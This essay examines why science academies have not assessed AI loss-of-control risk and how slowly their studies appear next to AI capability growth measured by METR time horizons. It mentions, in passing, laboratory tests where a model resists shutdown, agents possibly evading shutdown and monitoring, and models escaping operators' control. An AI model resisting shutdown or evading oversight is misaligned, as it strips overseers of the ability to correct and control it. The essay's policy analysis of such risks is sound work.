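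An academy committee that needs consensus could still address loss-of-control risk by setting out a research agenda, because people who disagree about how likely a disaster is can often agree on what to study. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. The US study of safety-critical systems also produced a research agenda, so the format would be familiar.

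Another option is to collect experts' separate judgments and publish the spread. A working paper described in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) drew on 272 specialists from 37 countries. They rated 24 risks for 2025 to 2030 and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes, according to Axios.

That result needs careful reading. An event could count as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people or if it cost more than $100 billion. A very expensive cyberattack could meet the second condition without killing anyone. The estimates are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within the period would be

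1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The risks surely overlap, so the true combined figure would be lower. But the experts may have judged each risk without considering what their answers implied together. An academy that ran such a survey could show participants the combined figure and ask whether they would revise their answers.

### Company knowledge and conflicts of interest

AI companies hold much of the data on frontier models, and conflict-of-interest rules can make it hard for academies to use the companies' experts. In September 2026, for example, 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society wrote to its president about AI. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins by stating that no signatory has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, a mathematician who also belongs to the Society, supported the letter, but his collaborations with the industry made him ineligible to sign. He explained this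 in a note introducing Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*.

Experts' conflicts of interest don't explain why there is no academy report, though they may make one worse. Company experts have already reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, briefed a US committee and sat on the Royal Society's 2017 working group. In 1974 the experts had an even more direct interest, since several members of Berg's committee, including Berg, did the kind of research they wanted to restrict.

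### Other bodies already cover the subject

An academy could reasonably leave loss of control to organisations set up to study it, since supporting a specialist report may well be a better use of its time than writing a second one. After the Bletchley summit, Britain's four national academies offered their experts' help with "horizon scanning and responding to risks" in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. The Royal Society, one of the four, later helped review the *International AI Safety Report*.

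The timing weakens this explanation. The Royal Society's first report, the first G7 statement and the US study of human-AI teams all appeared before the summit, when the *International AI Safety Report* did not yet exist. The EU's Scientific Panel started work only in June 2026, two years after SAPEA's review of AI in science. Climate change also counts against the explanation, because academies still write about it regularly even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has published assessments since 1990.

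The specialist bodies also leave some work undone. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so an American official who wants them would still have reason to ask the National Academies.

### Doubtful members and political pressure

Some academy members think warnings about AI catastrophe are exaggerated. Adrian Smith, then the Royal Society's president, wrote in 2023 that hype about existential risk could distract from known problems. It is hard to say how common this opinion is, because no academy seems to have polled its members on it.

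Uncertainty about a risk can also be a reason to investigate it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he had long been more anxious about climate change than about extinction by AI. He agreed to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal, thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do more for safety, at least in the short term, but he wants mathematicians to help too. Gowers argues for their involvement on the grounds that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

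The arithmetic is right for a population of just over eight billion, but it assumes that mathematicians can achieve the reduction. An academy could examine that assumption, for instance by asking which safety problems are precise enough for mathematicians to work on.

There is less evidence that academies fear political trouble. When Paul Nurse became president of the Royal Society, he used interviews with the BBC and The Times to criticise people who put ideology ahead of evidence, according to the Royal Society's *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025). The US academies' study of greenhouse gases also put them in direct disagreement with their government. Both cases show that academies will defend established science in public. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because leaders willing to do that may still avoid entering a dispute among scientists.

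US and European reports say little about catastrophic and loss-of-control risk, probably mainly because their committees were asked narrow questions and interpreted them narrowly. The need for agreement better explains why the G7 statement is vague. Neither would have stopped the Royal Society from choosing the subject, so its priorities and its members' doubts probably mattered more.

### Why members' warnings do not bind their academies

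Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is a Fellow of both the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Canada. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls reducing that risk "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, he also signed a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

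None of these signatures commits an academy, because election to an academy does not authorise a member to speak for it. If a Fellow's signature were enough to commit the Royal Society, the Society would also have to adopt the opinions of Fellows who think the danger is imaginary.

The mathematicians' letter came closer to changing an academy's position because it was addressed directly to the Royal Society. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that nearly 200 researchers had signed within a day. The signatories asked the Society to recognise the emergency publicly and use its authority to persuade the government and the media. Kovalenko's *Mathematicians speak of an extraordinary threat from AI* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian, reported that they proposed no plan for regulation and no moratorium.

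They wrote that, in their own field, the leading models had gone in three months from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. They expected similar progress in areas such as cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents. Green, one of the mathematicians behind the letter, added that they could see this progress independently, which counters the suspicion that AI companies are only advertising their products.

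Mathematicians are very well placed to judge this point because they can check a proof themselves. But a proof only shows what a model can do, and doesn't show whether it would resist its operators. The letter is therefore strong evidence about the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence about loss of control.

On 29 October the Society hosted the conference Mathematics in the Age of AI, which Green and Jon Keating convened. According to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, about 300 people filled the Society's London headquarters and another 700 joined online. By then 500 more mathematicians had endorsed the letter. Luckhurst wondered whether a conference was the response the signatories had wanted.

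A conference on mathematics was a narrow answer to a letter about humanity and civilisation, and probably an inadequate one. But the Society had a decent reason not to declare an emergency straight away. Its advice is valuable partly because a working group and outside reviewers have checked it, and declaring an emergency in response to a letter would have skipped those checks. The Society could still have asked a small group to test the letter's claims and publish a short briefing.

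### Proper restraint or missing advice?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a good case for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is greater than zero, and they include catastrophe caused by misaligned AI in this category. They worry that governments acting on such fears could impose drastic policies that do harm, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few organisations. They would rather make society more resilient, which helps against many dangers even if the most extreme one never occurs.

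On this view, an academy should be slow to endorse a forecast it cannot check. Governments trust academies on subjects such as vaccines because academies are usually right, and a false alarm about AI could damage that trust. Recombinant DNA research gives the argument some support, since regulators relaxed the rules on it within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

The argument for academies to address loss of control is that governments are already making decisions about it. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, pointed out in November 2025 that California's Senate Bill 53, a bill in the US Senate and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international guardrails against loss of control, and argued that the United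 States and China would have to take part.

If academies stay silent, officials working on such rules will get more of their advice from companies that sell AI and groups that campaign against it. An official who reads the National Academies' September 2026 account could also easily conclude that scientists see no serious question about control, when the academies have not examined the question.

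The two positions overlap, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, through research on risks, monitoring of failures and guidance on how much weight to give different kinds of evidence. Academies are well suited to providing that guidance. For example, they could assess how much a laboratory test in which a model resists being shut down reveals about how a model behaves in ordinary use. Restraint is a good reason not to publish a probability of extinction, but academies should still assess the evidence.

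## How long academy studies take compared with AI progress

An academy that agreed to assess the evidence on loss of control would find it difficult to publish before that evidence went out of date, because AI changes so much in the time a committee needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The US academies' study of AI and work came out almost four years after Congress ordered it.

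### Five studies, from request to release

Academies don't always publish every date in a study's history, so the table has gaps. The models in brackets were at or near the frontier at the time.

| Study | Request | Work under way | Evidence ends | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI and the future of work | January 2021 (GPT-3) | March 2023 (GPT-4) | – | November 2024 (o1-preview) |
| US, safety-critical machine learning | Probably 2022 (GPT-3.5) | By July 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | End of 2024 (o1) | October 2025 (GPT-5) |
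| Australia, generative AI | After November 2022 (ChatGPT) | – | – | By June 2023 (GPT-4) |
| EU, AI in science | July 2023 (GPT-4) | October 2023 (GPT-4) | January 2024 (GPT-4) | April 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| US, AI and cybersecurity | – | By April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | – | June 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The 2022 date for the National Academies study *Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications* is a guess based on the project number on its page, DEPS-CSTB-22-01.

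The wait for advice and the age of the evidence behind it are separate problems. The European Commission waited nine months for its advice, but the experts had finished their review only about three months before the advice came out. The evidence in the safety-critical study was nearly ten months old when the National Academies released the study on 22 October 2025.

### A study of work that missed its deadline

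The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) took the longest of the five. Congress ordered it in a defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. The National Science Foundation had to contract for the study, and a report was due within two years, according to an online summary, *CIV: National Academies Artificial Intelligence Impact Study on Workforce*. The committee met in person in March 2023, two months after that deadline, and held nine other meetings online. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the report appeared in November 2024, about 22 months late.

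The in-person meeting took place 26 months after the law, and the report came out 46 months after it. Some of the online meetings may have come earlier, but much of the delay probably had nothing to do with how fast the committee wrote. The delay also helped, because a report delivered on time would have come out about a month after ChatGPT and before GPT-4, when nobody could have said much about how language models affect jobs. Workshift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers* notes that the committee found people had adopted these models faster than expected.

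The committee described scenarios for the future of work instead of forecasting it in detail. It said that predicting exactly how AI will change, or all its effects on the economy and society, was impossible, as quoted in Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024). It thought AI could complement people's expertise and create new kinds of valuable work if people designed it to. Avoiding detailed forecasts has helped the report stay accurate, but the report would be little help to an official deciding how many workers to retrain.

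Congress had wanted recommendations as well as findings, according to the same online summary, but the National Academies agreed to a statement of task that excluded them. Their news release was still headlined *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*, which is good advice that also applies to the Academies.

### Turning a delay into capability growth

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI against the time people need for the same work. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

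If horizons double at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is:

factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a ten-month delay means growth by a factor of 2^(10 ÷ 3.6), or about 7, and a two-year delay means a factor of 2^(24 ÷ 3.6), or about 100. In December 2026, the evidence in the safety-critical study is two years old. A study keeps aging after its release, so even a committee that publishes immediately can't avoid the problem.

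The comparison depends heavily on the rate of AI progress used. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems, gave a doubling time of 4.8 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 41 days | Growth in 10 months | Growth in 24 months |
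|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 1.2 times | 3 times | 13 times |
| 4.8 months (WeirdML, 2023–2026) | 1.2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.2 times | 5 times | 48 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.3 times | 7 times | 100 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024, as of January 2026) | 1.4 times | 11 times | 295 times |

The older rate, one doubling every 196 days, is a better fit for older studies. At that rate, time horizons would have grown about 140-fold in the 46 months between the defence act and the report on work.

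A rough check is possible for the safety-critical study. The best models' time horizon, as measured by METR, rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, which would multiply it by about 52 over two years. METR used harder tasks for the later figure, so the comparison probably understates the growth, and a factor between 50 and 100 seems a fair estimate.

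Small errors in the doubling time also compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the doubling time is 3.6 months, a change of up to 10 percent either way puts the growth factor over two years anywhere between 67 and 170.

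Progress is also uneven. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version. Leading models thus hardly improved on METR's tasks while the European experts were writing, so taking a few months did little to make their work outdated. WeirdML shows a larger increase, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 1.1 hours for Claude 3 Opus, but the margins of error overlap. The safety-critical committee faced faster progress, with METR's estimate rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August.

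### What time horizons do not measure

A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model works alone. METR reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

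METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR compares the models with people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer in their first week. These people take longer than an experienced employee. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

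The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added longer tasks.

Models did worse on the tasks in the update that required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but noted that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. A committee studying how well AI can plan scientific research may therefore have more time than the factor of 100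 suggests.

Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this account, a tenfold increase since early 2025 is more progress than a tenfold increase from GPT-4's level.

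Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their own companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, an academy's statements about AI in real workplaces will go out of date more slowly than its statements about benchmarks.

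However, Naam compared company data with horizons estimated from a different capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Company records could also include tasks nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does in ordinary work, but weaker evidence of how much.

A horizon measures neither danger nor reliability, which is its most important omission for AI risk. A model whose horizon has grown sevenfold may be able to carry out a longer attack, but the horizon doesn't show whether it would attempt one, and the model isn't seven times as likely to escape its operators' control. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for an engineer who needs fewer than one error in a billion.

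### Which findings go out of date

Statements about what AI can't do become outdated fastest, because a single success refutes them. The AI-designed phages cast doubt on the biology committee's conclusion that AI couldn't design new viruses, but its finding that AI could design toxins will stay correct. Academies can't avoid making claims about what AI is unable to do, but they should date each claim and describe the result that would overturn it.

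A conclusion also stays true for longer when it rests on a wide margin. If models had cut their errors by a factor of 100 since the safety-critical study, the gap it reported would shrink from a factor of 30 million to a factor of 300,000, and its main conclusion would still hold. A report that called a model unsafe because it made twice as many errors as the rules allow could be wrong by the time it was published.

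Findings about method last much longer. The number of error-free trials that testers need to show a very low error rate comes from probability theory, so better models won't change it. Advice to set up an incident-reporting body stays useful until one exists, though it may need to go to a different agency if the government reorganises.

Claims about jobs probably become outdated at an intermediate rate, because employers need time to change how they work after a better model is released.

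A forecast of AI progress can seem out of date before an academy committee has even chosen its members, yet later measurements can still fall within its range. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. By 5 March she thought this much too conservative, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours on its new tasks, which is close to her original median and within her range, so a committee that had published that range in January would not have needed to withdraw it in March.

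### How the climate study took 41 days

The National Academies can work very fast. On 7 August 2025, they announced a study of whether greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare in the United States (Lowry, 2025, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*). They released the report 41 days later, on 17 September. At the current rate, AI time horizons grow by only about 30 percent in that time.

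The study was fast partly because nobody had to negotiate a contract with an agency. The project page of the National Academies (2025) lists two of the institution's own funds as sponsors. The question was also narrow, since the committee concentrated on what scientists had learned since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made its original finding in 2009. The committee had a firm deadline because the EPA was accepting comments on its plan to withdraw the finding only until 22 September.

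The existing literature probably helped the committee most. It could use decades of observations, peer-reviewed papers, earlier scientific assessments and more than 200 public comments, according to Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. More than a dozen outside experts reviewed the draft.

The Academies also made exceptions to their conflict-of-interest rules for two members. One held shares in Chevron, and the other held shares in Chevron, Shell and the engine maker Cummins. The Academies had decided that they could not find equally qualified people without a conflict, and they published their reasons for both exceptions.

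Before the report was out, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a think tank that campaigns against much climate regulation, predicted a "rush job". It pointed out that the public could comment on the proposed members until 11 September. The Academies published the report six days later, so the committee almost certainly wrote most of its draft, and the reviewers read it, while the membership was still provisional. The institute considered this improper because a member the Academies later removed would already have influenced the text.

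That objection is fair, and shorter timetables make the problem worse. Provisional members also attend the first meeting of an ordinary study, but the Academies then have months to replace someone. The institute's letter dealt with the process and predated the report, so it doesn't show that any of the climate findings were wrong.

Other critics thought the problem was political. James Comer, the Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, called the study "a blatant partisan act" and objected to the use of private donors' money. Speakers at the report's launch replied that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider the Academies' input, and that using endowments protected the study's independence. Self-funding keeps a sponsor from influencing the study's question, but it also means that no official has requested the study.

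The Department of Energy had taken a different shortcut that year. Its secretary, Chris Wright, chose five authors who had all been sceptical of leading climate assessments, and the EPA used their report as part of its case. Two environmental groups sued, alleging that the department had hidden the panel's existence for months and picked only people who shared one point of view. Wright disbanded the panel on 3 September. Small groups that already agree can write quickly, but readers have little reason to trust them on a disputed question.

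One of the five, Judith Curry, argued that policymakers need to see scientists' disagreements and that seeking consensus had hidden them. Her argument supports publishing dissent more than it supports handpicking authors. Publishing dissent could also make a study faster, because a committee might otherwise spend weeks looking for wording everyone could accept.

An AI committee would have a less settled literature to work from than the climate committee did. It could start from the *International AI Safety Report*, as the climate committee did with earlier assessments, but much of the other evidence is in company documents and preprints. Forty-one days might be enough to check a specific claim, such as whether an AI agent has evaded a shutdown outside a test, but not to judge how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether.

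### Fewer staff and less federal money

In June 2025, two months before the climate study began, the National Academies announced a restructuring that moved most of the work of five divisions into two centres, one for health, people and places and the other for science and technology. The National Academies (2025) said this followed a year of analysis and would make them "more streamlined, more nimble". They also acknowledged that federal budgets and policies were changing quickly.

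The Academies then had fewer people to do the work. The National Research Council, their operating arm, lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026). Its spending fell by 8 percent in 2025, from $205 million to $189 million. The part that covers committee meetings and staff pay fell by 14 percent, while the part that mostly passes through to grants and fellowships rose by 12 percent, so the 8 percent figure understates the loss to the Academies' own studies.

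The Academies spent 27 percent less money from the National Science Foundation, which had paid for the report on work. They spent 20 percent less from NASA and 10 percent more from the Department of Energy. A spokesperson cautioned that these figures don't measure cancelled or new awards, since an award often pays for several years of work.

In 2026 President Trump and Republican lawmakers proposed ending federal funding for the Academies, alleging conflicts of interest on climate panels. That August the Academies hired a lobbying firm led by a former Republican senator. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of their current studies, said that staff shortages and other cutbacks had affected even work funded largely by private donors. A foundation therefore can't assume that funding an AI study will be enough to get it done quickly.

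The National Academy of Sciences ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million, partly because it froze hiring and charged its members much higher dues. The surplus is more than 11 times the grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the safety-critical study. The academy could afford to start a study of loss of control without a sponsor, but it also has good reason to keep a reserve while the government threatens to stop paying.

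### Rapid papers, standing committees and regular updates

Rapid expert consultations are the easiest remedy for slow studies, because the National Academies already publish them. They suit questions about what current models can do, since a few specialists can summarize the latest results and have reviewers check the summary. But the Academies reserve the format for topics that already have a body of evidence, so a paper on whether monitoring catches misbehaving agents might qualify, while one on the overall risk of losing control of AI might not. For broader questions, Australia's rapid report is a better template.

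A standing committee would save time before the writing starts. The Academies could check members for conflicts of interest and agree on a budget once, then ask some members to write whenever something important happened. They have already published rapid consultations under a standing committee on infectious diseases. For AI, they would have to recheck for conflicts fairly often, because researchers move between universities and companies. The committee would also need steady funding, which is hard for the Academies to promise when they have just lost dozens of contracts.

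Regular updates let a report cover developments after its publication. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8 times between quarterly updates, 3.2 times between half-yearly ones and 10 times between annual ones. The *International AI Safety Report* added two short updates between its main editions for this reason. Quarterly updates would be a lot of work for an academy, since its staff would have to arrange outside review each time, and readers would gain little from four new versions a year of a chapter on engineering methods.

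A cheaper plan would be to keep the slower committee process for methods and institutions and have a small standing group check claims about capabilities twice a year. The Academies don't revise old reports, but they could publish a reviewed note of a few pages alongside each one. A note on the safety-critical study could replace its benchmark figures and its assessment of language models while leaving its advice about testing and backup systems unchanged.
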